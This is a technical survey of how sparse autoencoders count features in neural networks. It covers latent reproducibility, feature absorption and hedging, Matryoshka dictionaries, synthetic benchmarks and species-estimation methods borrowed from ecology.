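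The evidence is weaker for GPT-2. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would contain about 59% of the squared length of any direction in the layer, so finding latents inside a subspace that large narrows down their directions only a little. The lower spread of the unstable latents may also partly reflect their smaller number, since about 1,600 unstable latents fill the space less evenly than 8,500 stable ones would. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results do not prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

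### Neighbour crowding

Lim and colleagues looked for ways to predict a latent's stability from a single run. The best predictor was neighbour crowding, a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one is more crowded 82% of the time. Activation frequency alone ranks such pairs correctly only 61% of the time. However, the study excluded latents that fired less than about once in 13,000 tokens, so the 61% figure is little evidence about the rarest latents.

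They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose directions. A crowded latent might also be matched just because many directions lie nearby, so they compared when matched latents fired. The median correlation between partners was 0.90, while the second-best candidate in the other run had a correlation of at most 0.03. The stable latents therefore matched closely in behaviour as well as direction.

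Lim and colleagues count this against the subspace explanation. However, the check covers stable latents, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues proposed reproducible subspaces to explain unstable ones. The finding that unstable latents are relatively isolated is harder to reconcile with that explanation, because latents confined to a small subspace should be crowded together.

A stable latent and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary point in similar directions but fire on different tokens, as fragments of a split feature would. Some of the most reproducible latents could therefore be pieces of the same feature, which complicates the feature count.

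### Overlap between different training data

In all the large seed comparisons above, the runs used the data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues think makes them easier to match. Peng and colleagues made a harder comparison by training on different texts. For each of two embedding models, they trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections: a full set of texts, the datasets built from Wikipedia, the datasets not built from it, and two random groups of datasets.

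Between any two collections, 26% to 59% of the latents had a one-to-one match in direction. For comparison, Peng and colleagues computed each collection's principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary most. At most 15% of these matched, and the median was 1%. Similar data therefore do not automatically produce similar directions. But principal components are a weak baseline, because components with nearly equal variance can rotate substantially when the data change slightly.

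Comparing this match rate with the rate between seeds is more informative. The two Gemini dictionaries of width 32,768 that differed only in their seeds matched on just 54.5% of their directions, so much of the mismatch between collections may come from training rather than the texts. Latents that were common in both collections were more likely to match, as the recovery principle predicts. A latent for something mentioned often in only one collection may have no match in the other dictionary, even if training works perfectly.

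### What an unmatched latent means for the count

Suppose two dictionaries of 16,384 latents match on 75% of them, the average in the GPT-2 experiment. Each has 4,096 unmatched latents, and the combined feature count depends on what those latents are.

| Explanation of the unmatched latents | Features in the two dictionaries together |
|---|---|
| Real features that the other run missed | 20,480 |
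| Different descriptions of the same subspaces | 12,288, plus an unknown number in those subspaces |
| Training artefacts | 12,288 |

These figures treat every matched latent as one feature, which splitting makes doubtful.

The first explanation has some support from latents that are easy to interpret. One of Paulo and Belrose's unmatched latents fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1, yet its similarity to its assigned partner was only 0.10. If all unmatched latents were real features, a single dictionary would badly undercount the total. The 35% of latents found in only one of nine runs would be about 103,000 features, more than three times the width of any one dictionary.

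A convincing description is weak evidence, though. Heap and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that high scores of this kind do not guarantee that a dictionary has recovered features the model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues also got high scores from their random GPT-2, where few latents were stable.

If unmatched latents describe the same subspace in different ways, adding them up across runs counts that subspace repeatedly. The subspace's dimension does not give the number of features either. In the artificial example, the plane has two dimensions but contains 20 features, and comparing runs would not reveal that number.

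Some unmatched latents are probably artefacts, since more data and better training reduce their number. If all of them were artefacts, the stable latents would be the best estimate. But keeping only the stable latents would discard rare features that training finds only sometimes. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from highly reproducible latents and trained it further. Some latents moved to less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

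The number of stable latents also depends on the method. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim et al., 2026) replaced the encoder with a separate search for the best latent activations on each input. On the image model CLIP, about 9,000 of the dictionary's 12,288 latents then matched across seeds, compared with 4,000 for a standard ReLU autoencoder. The standard dictionary had one latent for beer bottles, while the new one had separate latents for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. The additional reproducible latents could be new features or finer divisions of old ones.

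As Choi and colleagues widened their dictionaries, the number of reproducible latents grew slowly or levelled off for most of the older methods, particularly on image models, but kept rising with the new method. A researcher using only the older methods could have wrongly concluded that there were no more features to find, when the methods themselves were limiting the count.

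## Feature absorption and feature hedging as distortions of the count

A latent can reappear in every run and still not correspond to one of the network's features. Many features depend on each other. Every greyhound is a dog, for example, and some topics tend to come up together. An autoencoder can use these relationships to lower its loss without learning the features themselves. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent covers. In feature hedging, a dictionary with too few latents mixes parts of the missing features into the latents it has.

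### A latent for "starts with S" that misses "short"

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents for an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 detects words that start with "s" with an F1 score of 0.81 but does not fire on "short". Gemma can still name the first letter of "short" because latent 1085, which fires on "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, supplies that information.

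To show this, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a labelled property from the activations. The direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for "s", about a fifth of that of latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Switching it off hurt Gemma's spelling of "short" far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect.

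### Why absorption lowers the loss

Suppose the features "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular unit vectors w₁ and w₂, and each feature has strength 1 when present. The activation is then w₁ for "sand" and w₁ + w₂ for "short". Two dictionaries reconstruct both activations exactly.

| Directions in the dictionary | Latents active on "sand" | Latents active on "short" | L1 penalty on "short" |
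|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ and w₂ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| w₁ and w₁ + w₂ | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

The combined direction lowers the penalty for the same reason that "sidewalktree" did. In the second dictionary, the general latent must be off on "short", or the reconstruction would contain w₁ twice. An encoder direction of w₁ − w₂ can do this, since it gives 1 on "sand" and 0 on "short".

Chanin and colleagues prove that the specific latent can take over any share of w₁, up to all of it, without adding error, and that the penalty falls steadily as this share grows. Training therefore favours full absorption, even if the network uses the two features separately. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that only the reconstruction term of the loss is directly tied to the network's behaviour.

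In an experiment with four perpendicular features and four latents, the autoencoder recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When one feature, present on 5% of inputs, occurred only with another, present on 25%, the autoencoder absorbed the more common feature into the latent for the rarer one, but still recovered the two unrelated features. A BatchTopK autoencoder in a similar experiment did the same, although it has no L1 penalty. Absorption lets it represent both features with one active latent instead of two, so it can use the other to reconstruct something else.

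Absorption can also be partial. When the general feature varied in strength, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 on inputs with both features at full strength, and did not fire when the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75. The specific latent contains the two features in a fixed proportion, so the general latent can only add whatever amount of the general feature is missing. Peng and colleagues assume that a specific feature is sometimes stronger than its general one. This rules out exact absorption, because the specific latent would then contribute too much of the general feature, and the general latent would have to be negative to remove the excess.

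### How common absorption is

To measure absorption across many dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma prompts that paired every word except the last with its first letter. They used the activations on the last word to calculate an absorption rate for each letter.

1. Find the latents that detect the letter. A letter may have more than one, such as separate latents for "L" and "l", so the researchers kept adding latents to a small classifier as long as each raised its F1 score by more than 0.03.
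2. Collect the words on which all these latents are silent but the probe gives the right letter.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much switching off each active latent would lower the model's score for the right letter relative to the other letters.
4. Count the word as absorbed if one latent's effect exceeds every other latent's by at least 1 and its direction has a similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

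The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe gets right.

The researchers applied this to Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and to dictionaries they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Every dictionary showed some absorption. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0, and it varied greatly between letters. Letter latents in dictionaries with a low L0 also tended to miss many of the right words but rarely fire on wrong ones, while a high L0 had the opposite effect. No latent matched the probe's accuracy.

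This rate probably understates absorption, because it excludes words on which several latents share the general feature's role or the general latent still fires weakly. The measurement also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has already copied the letter to the end of the prompt. But spelling may be unusually prone to absorption, since each word always starts with the same letter. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts and reports partial and full absorption separately. It measures how much of the probe's direction each latent supplies, without switching latents off.

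Such scores are harder to check against a known answer. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) lists three common scores that researchers can validate on artificial data with known features, but the absorption rate is not one of them.

### Hedging in a dictionary that is too narrow

Absorption requires a latent for each of the two features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied the case of a single latent for both. Again, a general feature was present on 25% of inputs and a specific one on a fifth of those. The latent learned a mixture in which the specific feature's share was about a quarter of the general feature's, whereas ideally it would have represented only the general feature.

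We can calculate why. Let the latent's direction make an angle θ with w₁, tilted towards w₂, and let its activation be the dot product of this direction with the input. The average squared error is then

0.20 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ).

The first term comes from inputs with the general feature alone, and the second from inputs with both features. At θ = 0, the latent represents the general feature perfectly, and the error is 0.05. The error reaches its minimum of 0.038 at about 13°, where the latent's direction is proportional to w₁ + 0.24w₂. Tilting the latent adds a little error on the common inputs, which have only the general feature, but removes more error on the inputs with both.

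A stronger sparsity penalty didn't stop the latent from mixing in the specific feature, because that feature never occurs alone, so the mixture doesn't make the latent fire more often. When the features were only positively correlated, a strong enough penalty did prevent hedging. When they were negatively correlated, the latent included the missing feature with a minus sign, and increasing the penalty had no effect. Hedging therefore requires only a correlation between features, whereas full absorption requires one feature to imply the other.

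The same calculation suggests that hedging reveals little about very rare features. If the specific feature is present on only 1% of the general feature's occurrences, its share in the best mixture is about 0.01, and hedging recovers only about 1% of the error from omitting the specific feature. A latent could contain small amounts of thousands of such features, each too small to identify.

To look for hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained a dictionary, added 64 latents and continued training. They also continued training a copy without the extra latents. If an old latent had been hedging, it should lose the missing feature's contribution once a new latent represents that feature. The researchers therefore measured how far the old latents' directions had shifted, relative to the copy, within the space spanned by the new latents. They subtracted the shift expected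 for random directions and called the result the hedging degree.

On Gemma 2 2B, the hedging degree was highest at widths of 4,096 and below. It fell sharply as width increased but was still above zero at 65,536, the largest width tested. In one example, a new latent fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use for these and other links.

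A complete dictionary would have no missing features for new latents to take over, so a hedging degree of zero would be a sign of convergence. A positive value is weaker evidence that features are missing, because new latents could also shift old ones by taking over part of a manifold or a frequent combination of known features.

### Too few active latents

A dictionary with enough latents can still mix features if too few can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained dictionaries of 50 latents on artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 11, the dictionary recovered every feature. At 18, many latents were right but others mixed features. At 5, every latent mixed correlated features. All three dictionaries had 50 latents, so counting them would not have revealed the difference.

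Training produced these mixtures because they reconstruct better than the correct features. With an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one containing the 50 true directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove for a simple case that even an autoencoder that starts with the right directions will move away from them if L0 is too low. Comparing dictionaries by their error at a fixed low L0 can therefore favour the wrong one. Raising L0 late in training did not fully repair the mixed latents, although lowering it from too high a value worked.

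The correct L0 for a real model is unknown, but it can be estimated from signs of mixing. Latents that contain parts of the same features point in more similar directions, and in the artificial data the average similarity between pairs of latents was lowest at the correct L0. For dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply once L0 dropped below about 200. Small sets of latents also detected labelled properties best at an L0 near 200. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, which this evidence suggests is too low.

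The method is better at ruling out low L0 values than at finding a precise optimum, because some of the curves are nearly flat over a wide range. There may also be no single best value, since at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely.

The best L0 also depends on width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the autoencoder only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 was about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are active on average. A wider dictionary includes more of the features present on each input, so it needs more active latents. Many comparisons hold L0 fixed while width grows, as Leask and colleagues did with their GPT-2 dictionaries, so an L0 that suits the narrow dictionaries can be too low for the wide ones.

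### Matryoshka dictionaries

The most widely studied remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka autoencoder of Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Its latents form nested groups. In the version for Gemma 2 2B, the groups contain the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and all 65,536 latents. Each group is trained to reconstruct the activation on its own, and the loss sums the errors of all five.

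Suppose the smallest group contains the latent for "starts with S" but not the one for "short". If the general latent fires on "short", the group's reconstruction lacks only w₂ and has a squared error of 1. If absorption stops the general latent from firing, the reconstruction lacks both directions and the squared error is 2. The full dictionary reconstructs the word exactly in both cases, but absorption now increases the total error.

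In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found a latent for female words in an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on the name "Lily", which had a latent of its own. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a general latent that still fired on "Lily".

The table compares two dictionaries of 65,536 latents for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40.

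| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

If we counted letter latents as features, we would get about 78 letter features from the BatchTopK dictionary and 26 from the Matryoshka one, although both describe the same layer.

However, the smallest groups are narrow dictionaries, so they hedge. If a group has room for the general feature but not the specific one, its best latent is the mixture w₁ + 0.24w₂ from the single-latent example. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the two can cancel when balanced. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tried to balance them by giving smaller groups less weight in the loss. In artificial data with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group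 gave a nearly perfect dictionary.

On Gemma 2 2B, multiplying the weight by a constant factor of about 0.75 for each smaller group gave better results on several tests than either an ordinary dictionary or a standard Matryoshka dictionary. Absorption stayed low, but neither absorption nor hedging disappeared completely. A single weight also cannot always balance every family of features.

### How each distortion changes the count

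Hedging lowers the count because one latent represents several features. Absorption by itself leaves the number of latents unchanged. In the example, two features still have two latents, but one latent misses some cases of its feature and the other combines both features. But if specific latents absorb every case of a general feature, the general latent never fires and the count drops by one.

A strong sparsity penalty can also merge features. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive a threshold above which one shared latent is cheaper than separate latents for a family of related features. Suppose n specific features are active at once, and each consists of a shared direction plus a perpendicular part of length α. If each active latent costs λ, separate latents cost nλ and leave no error. One shared latent costs λ and leaves an error of nα². The shared latent is cheaper when

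λ > α²n/(n − 1).

For n = 3 and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. On artificial data, the observed transition was within 15% of the prediction in all 30 settings tested. Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, but it lowers the count, whereas absorption in the first-letter task leaves a latent for each feature.

A larger example shows how much too high or too low the count can be. Suppose a network has 1,000 features with perpendicular directions, grouped into 100 families of one general feature and nine specific ones. Every text activates the general feature and one specific feature from each of two families.

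| Strengths of features | Latents allowed per text | Smallest exact dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 400,950 |
| Always 1 | 2 or more | 900 |
| Vary independently | 4 | 1,000 |

If only one latent can be active at a time, the dictionary needs a separate latent for every possible text, which takes 400,950 latents (4,950 pairs of families times 81 combinations per pair). If two can be active, it can combine each specific feature with its general feature, which takes 900 latents, none of which represents a general feature alone. The dictionary has to represent all 1,000 features separately only if their strengths vary and four latents can be active at once.

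If a researcher trained increasingly wide dictionaries on such data with two active latents and fixed strengths, the count of alive latents could level off at 900, below the true number. With one active latent, the count could keep rising to 400 times the true number. At a width of 100, a good dictionary would have one hedged latent per family, containing the general feature and a ninth of each specific one. As width grew, hedging would decrease and absorption would increase.

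Comparisons between dictionaries can miss both distortions. The hedged latent at 13° has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the general feature, far above the usual threshold of 0.7. Removing the "starts with S" direction from latent 1085 would also barely change its direction, leaving a similarity of about 0.99. Comparing when latents fire is only slightly more sensitive to absorption. If a feature is present on 25% of inputs, a latent that misses a fifth of those inputs still has a correlation of 0.87 with the feature. The correlation drops below 0.7 only when the latent misses about 44% of them.

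### Whether wide dictionaries are mostly gaining mixtures

Researchers disagree about whether larger dictionaries make absorption worse. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider dictionaries and concluded that changing width or sparsity is not enough to solve the problem. Peng and colleagues expect general features to return in larger dictionaries. They prove a version of their recovery principle for families of one general and two specific features, showing that a dictionary will recover all three if the family is common enough compared with all the families ranked beyond a third of the dictionary's width. On their account, some of the 12 million alive latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary are mixtures caused by a low L0.

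One way to test this is to vary L0 at several widths. If a wide dictionary's extra latents are mostly mixtures that make up for a low L0, its advantage over a narrower one should shrink sharply when both can use more latents at once. The formula Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4 allows a rough check. Widening the dictionary from 131,072 to 16 million latents lowers the normalized error by about 0.12 with 32 active latents, and still by about 0.10 with 128.

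This suggests that most of the gain does not come from making up for a limit of 32. But 128 could be too low for GPT-4 too, because the best value for much smaller models was around 200. The extra latents could also be finer divisions of manifolds.

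## Experiments where the true number of features is known

Researchers have no list of GPT-4's features, so they can't check which of its latents are finer divisions of known features. With artificial data, a researcher chooses M directions as the features, makes each sample by adding up a few of them at random strengths, trains a dictionary on the samples alone, and then compares the dictionary with the original list. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, only synthetic models allow this kind of check.

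### Mean maximum cosine similarity

In 2022, researchers used artificial data to develop ways of counting the features in a real model. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions as the features. Each sample activated about five of them, with strengths between 0 and 1, and some features were more common than others.

The researchers trained autoencoders with an L1 penalty and scored them by mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS). For each true feature, this score takes the latent with the most similar direction, then averages over the features:

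MMCS = (1/M) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(wᵢ, dⱼ),

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and dⱼ that of latent j. With a suitable penalty, dictionaries recovered the features almost completely at any width from 512 to about eight times that. A high score therefore doesn't reveal the number of features, and in a real model there are no true directions to score against.

The researchers addressed this by comparing each dictionary with larger ones, using the smaller dictionary's latents in place of the true features. They reasoned that agreement should peak at the right width, because there are many incorrect dictionaries but only one correct one. Suppose there are two features, with perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂, and the larger dictionary contains both plus some arbitrary extra latents.

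| Smaller dictionary | Best matches in the larger one | Average |
|---|---|---|
| One latent mixing w₁ and w₂ equally | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| One latent for w₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Latents for w₁ and w₂ | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Latents for w₁ and w₂, and an arbitrary one | 1, 1, 0.3 | 0.77 |

The average peaks at the right width only if narrow dictionaries mix features, as in the first row. If they learn the most common features instead, as in the second row, agreement is already perfect below the right width. One reader suggested this explanation after noticing that similarity in the toy data seemed to peak at half the true number of features.

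Peng and colleagues simulated 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, with eight active on each sample and a power law corresponding roughly to α = 0.6. At widths from 128 to 2,048, between 93.6% and 96.1% of latents had a counterpart with similar activations in every larger dictionary. Agreement was almost the same at all these widths, though each was smaller than the number of features. In a second data set, 3,072 features formed families of one general and two specific features. The share of latents with matching directions rose from 61.5% at width 128 to 91.8% at width 2,048, so comparing dictionaries can detect mixing.

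The 2022 researchers also looked at dead latents. In the toy data, latents almost never died until the width passed 512, so the width at which they began to die roughly matched the true number of features. Later evidence suggests that this sign is less reliable. In *SynthSAEBench*, some dictionaries of 4,096 latents had many dead latents at a low L0, although the data contained 16,384 features. Poor training was probably the cause, and the latents counted as dead still fired occasionally.

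### A first estimate for a language model

The researchers then applied their methods to a language model with 31 million parameters, training dictionaries of up to 102,400 latents on the activations of its second layer. With a third method, they looked for widths at which both parts of the loss stay nearly constant over a range of penalties.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Dead latents | None, even at width 102,400 |
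| Stability of the loss | A sharp drop near width 1,000 and a flat region near 32,000, but no clear peak |
| Similarity to larger dictionaries | Never above about 0.4, with no clear peak |

Taken at face value, the absence of dead latents implies more than 100,000 features, or about 400 per dimension of the model's 256-dimensional residual stream. The researchers called this very weak evidence.

Two details of the training weaken the evidence further. The researchers had about 15 million activation vectors, fewer than 150 for each latent in the widest dictionary, and they later suspected that their autoencoders were severely undertrained. They also averaged the L1 penalty over all latents instead of summing it, so at the same penalty setting, each latent in a dictionary of 102,400 received only 1/200 of the penalty it would receive in a dictionary of 512. This probably helps explain why the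 wider dictionaries needed higher settings, and it may have kept alive some latents that a stronger penalty would have eliminated.

### The sparse-parity experiment

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) directly tested how the L1 penalty affects the feature count. They trained a network with 64 hidden neurons on three parity tasks. In each task, the network must determine whether an odd or even number of four particular bits are on, so it has a limited number of meaningful features to represent. They then trained autoencoders with between 32 and 1,024 latents on the hidden layer, using L1 weights from 0.01 to 10.

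Instead of counting alive latents, they calculated an effective number of features,

F = exp(−Σᵢ qᵢ ln qᵢ),

where qᵢ is latent i's share of the total activation. Four equally active latents give F = 4. If one of them accounts for 70% of the activation and the others for 10% each, F is only 2.6.

With an L1 weight of 0.1 or more, the effective number of features levelled off as the dictionaries grew. At 0.01, it kept rising across all the widths tested, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to the autoencoder splitting features into arbitrary pieces. At 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether.

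Bereska and colleagues compare counting features to measuring a coastline. A shorter ruler follows smaller bays and headlands, so the measured length increases, potentially without limit. A wider dictionary might likewise keep finding features at finer scales. They take the plateau in the feature count as evidence that, with enough regularization, the count reflects the network's own structure.

However, the same network produced both the plateau and the continued growth. We can dismiss the growth as splitting only because we know the tasks are small. We don't know this for a language model, so if a researcher raised the penalty until the count levelled off, the count might reflect the choice of penalty rather than the true number of features.

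The effective number, F, also gives little weight to rare features. Suppose all features have the same average strength. If their frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.5, F is only about 25, even with infinitely many features. If they follow Zipf's law, F is about 11,000 for a million features. F can therefore plateau while larger dictionaries are still finding new features.

To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 small networks to pass 20 features through five neurons. The effective number from autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the networks' weights. But a count that was always double the reference value would correlate just as well. They recommend using the measure to compare networks under identical settings, not as a literal count of features.

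### Data with a two-part power law

Three parity tasks provide too few features for a long tail. Song and colleagues built artificial data with many rare features and measured how well TopK dictionaries matched the true directions and each other. They first varied the ratio of latents to features while keeping all features equally common.

| True features | Latents | Average similarity to true features | Average similarity between runs |
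|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Agreement between runs was lower when the dictionary was too wide or too narrow for the true number of features, so a drop in agreement can't show which it is.

The next experiment used 800 features, divided into ten clusters whose frequencies followed Zipf's law. Each sample contained features from only one cluster. In a dictionary of 80 latents, the number of latents for each cluster was roughly proportional to the cluster's frequency raised to the power 1.4. By this formula, the most common cluster gets about 38 latents for its 80 features, and the least common gets one or two.

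Recovery was better in the more common clusters, but it did not strictly follow the order of frequency. All 80 features in the first cluster are more common than any other feature, so a dictionary that learned the most common features first would use all 80 latents on them. Instead, the rarer clusters got some latents, but too few to represent their features separately.

The largest experiment had 50,000 clusters. Their frequencies fell slowly with rank at first (α = 0.05), then much more steeply beyond rank 40,000 (α = 29). If the two parts of the curve meet, the last cluster is about 800 times rarer than the one where the steep part begins, and the rarest 10,000 clusters together supply about 0.3% of the samples.

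Song and colleagues trained dictionaries of 1,000 latents on these data. Matched pairs of latents that fired more often had more similar directions across runs, as the team also found in a real language model. They attribute this pattern to local shortages of latents. A common cluster may have at least as many latents as features, while a rare cluster has far too few, so each run represents it differently or not at all.

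The paper gives the number of true features as 400,000 in the text but 5,000 in a figure caption. Either way, the dictionary was much too narrow to contain them all. The experiment shows that having too few latents can make rare features hard to reproduce, but it does not show whether those features would become reproducible in a dictionary of the right width.

### Larger benchmarks

Choi and colleagues varied the true number of features and their frequencies. Their data had 768 dimensions and about 60 active features per sample. The table shows the average similarity between true features and their matched latents when all features were equally common.

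| True features | ReLU with L1 | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

The closest match to a given direction among 12,288 random ones would have a similarity of about 0.14, so the TopK dictionary in the last row had found almost none of the features. A researcher looking for accurately recovered features would have counted far fewer in the data with 12,288 features than in the data with 3,072.

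Rarity can't explain this failure, because each feature occurred about 4,900 times in the million training samples. Recovery was even worse when the frequencies were more unequal. But the team's own method searches for the best latent activations on each sample. It recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 combinations of number and frequency distribution, so the data contained enough information that the standard autoencoders failed to use.

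In these tests, dictionaries that agreed more between runs also tended to match the true features better, with a correlation of 0.90. This supports using reproducibility as a sign of correct features, although Song and colleagues' dictionaries with surplus latents were an exception.

*SynthSAEBench* uses more realistic data, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can occur only with its more general parent, and features are also weakly correlated. The benchmark's standard dictionary has 4,096 latents, a quarter as many as there are features.

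No type of autoencoder recovered the true features perfectly. The best, a Matryoshka dictionary, reached an average F1 score of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so most of the information was in the activations.

One type of autoencoder selects its latents one at a time, always choosing the one that best fits what remains of the activation. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, this autoencoder explained more of the variance but matched fewer of the true features. Reconstruction error could therefore fall because latents fit accidental overlaps between features, even as recovery of the features gets worse.

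### What transfers to real models

The benchmark's creators describe it as a lower bound on difficulty. They argue that an autoencoder that fails when every feature is a direction is unlikely to work on a language model, where some features may not be directions. If so, failures on artificial data would carry over to real models more reliably than successes.

Features may be harder to recover from some artificial data than from real activations, though. The benchmark's features have random directions, and each one's overlap with its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15. Its creators calculate that even ten trillion random directions would overlap less than this in a model with 6,000 dimensions. A trained network might also give features that often occur together more distinct directions than chance would.

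Artificial data also give researchers information they lack for real models. Song and colleagues set k to the true number of active features, and Choi and colleagues did the same for their TopK dictionaries. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate the right L0 from the similarity between latents. Their method still worked after they squeezed 50 features into 40 dimensions, but it doesn't give a precise value for real models.

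Correlations between features are another unknown. In the 2022 data, the probabilities of different features were related, but once these were fixed, each feature appeared independently of the others. An autoencoder trained on such data gains little by mixing features. *SynthSAEBench* includes correlations and hierarchies, but acknowledges that it isn't known how strong these should be or how many features a realistic data set should have.

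The tail is probably the least realistic part of these experiments. The rarest features in *SynthSAEBench* occur about once in 2,000 samples, whereas the largest Claude dictionary had an even chance of containing a feature for a concept that occurred once in about 12 million tokens. The rarest features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* occur about once in 330,000, which is still far more often than that concept.

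A more realistic test is feasible with the *SynthSAEBench* software, which can simulate a million features at about 7,000 samples per second on one graphics processor. At that speed, producing a hundred examples of a feature that occurs once in 12 million samples would take about two days. Researchers could then train dictionaries with widths below and above a million and see whether the number of alive latents levels off at the true count, levels off below it or rises past it.

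## Estimating unseen features from how often the seen ones occur

Ecologists can use how often they have seen each species to estimate how many they have missed. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years. He caught 118 species only once, 74 twice and 44 three times. He then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016) describes how later methods grew out of Fisher's answer.

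The rarely caught species are the most useful for estimating how many were missed. If Corbet had caught every species dozens of times, he would probably have missed very few. But he caught 118 species only once, so he must have missed many similarly rare ones by chance. The same reasoning could apply to a network's features if researchers can count something equivalent to a catch.

### The chance that the next butterfly is new

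Let n be the number of butterflies caught, s₁ the number of species caught once, s₂ the number caught twice, and so on. Take one butterfly out of the collection and check whether its species occurs among the rest. It doesn't only if the butterfly was the single specimen of its species, which is true of s₁ butterflies out of n. The chance that the next catch is a new species should therefore be about

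s₁/n.

This is the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of all species that have not yet appeared. If species i makes up a share pᵢ of all butterflies, the expected missing mass after n catches is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected number of singletons (species caught exactly once) in n + 1 catches is n + 1 times that sum. The estimate is approximate only because it uses the singletons from n catches instead of n + 1. Lee and Böhme (2024) note in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* that the resulting bias is at most 2/(n + 1).

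The species that Corbet caught up to 15 times account for 2,029 butterflies. He caught other species more often, so his missing mass was at most 118/2,029, or 5.8%.

Many species can be missing even when the missing mass is small. The missing mass is 1% whether one unseen species has a frequency of 1% or a million unseen species have a combined frequency of 1%. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian nonparametric inference for modal missing species and features*, address this by estimating an upper limit on the frequency of the most common unseen species. They apply the method to police records of a Mafia-type organization, to judge whether further investigation would likely uncover another large branch.

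### A lower bound on the number of missing species

Chao's estimator uses the species caught once and twice. Suppose that a species with expected number of catches λ is caught 0, 1 or 2 times with the Poisson probabilities e^−λ, λe^−λ and λ²e^−λ/2. Adding these up over all species gives the expected values of s₀, s₁ and s₂, where s₀ is the number of species missed. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

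(sum of λe^−λ)² ≤ (sum of e^−λ) × (sum of λ²e^−λ).

The left side is s₁² and the right side is s₀ × 2s₂, so

s₀ ≥ s₁²/(2s₂).

For Corbet's butterflies, this gives 118²/148, or about 94 missing species. A corrected version, which also works when no species was caught twice, gives 92. *CONSIGN* (2025), a paper that uses the estimator for image segmentation, points out that the result approaches a lower bound on the total as the sample grows.

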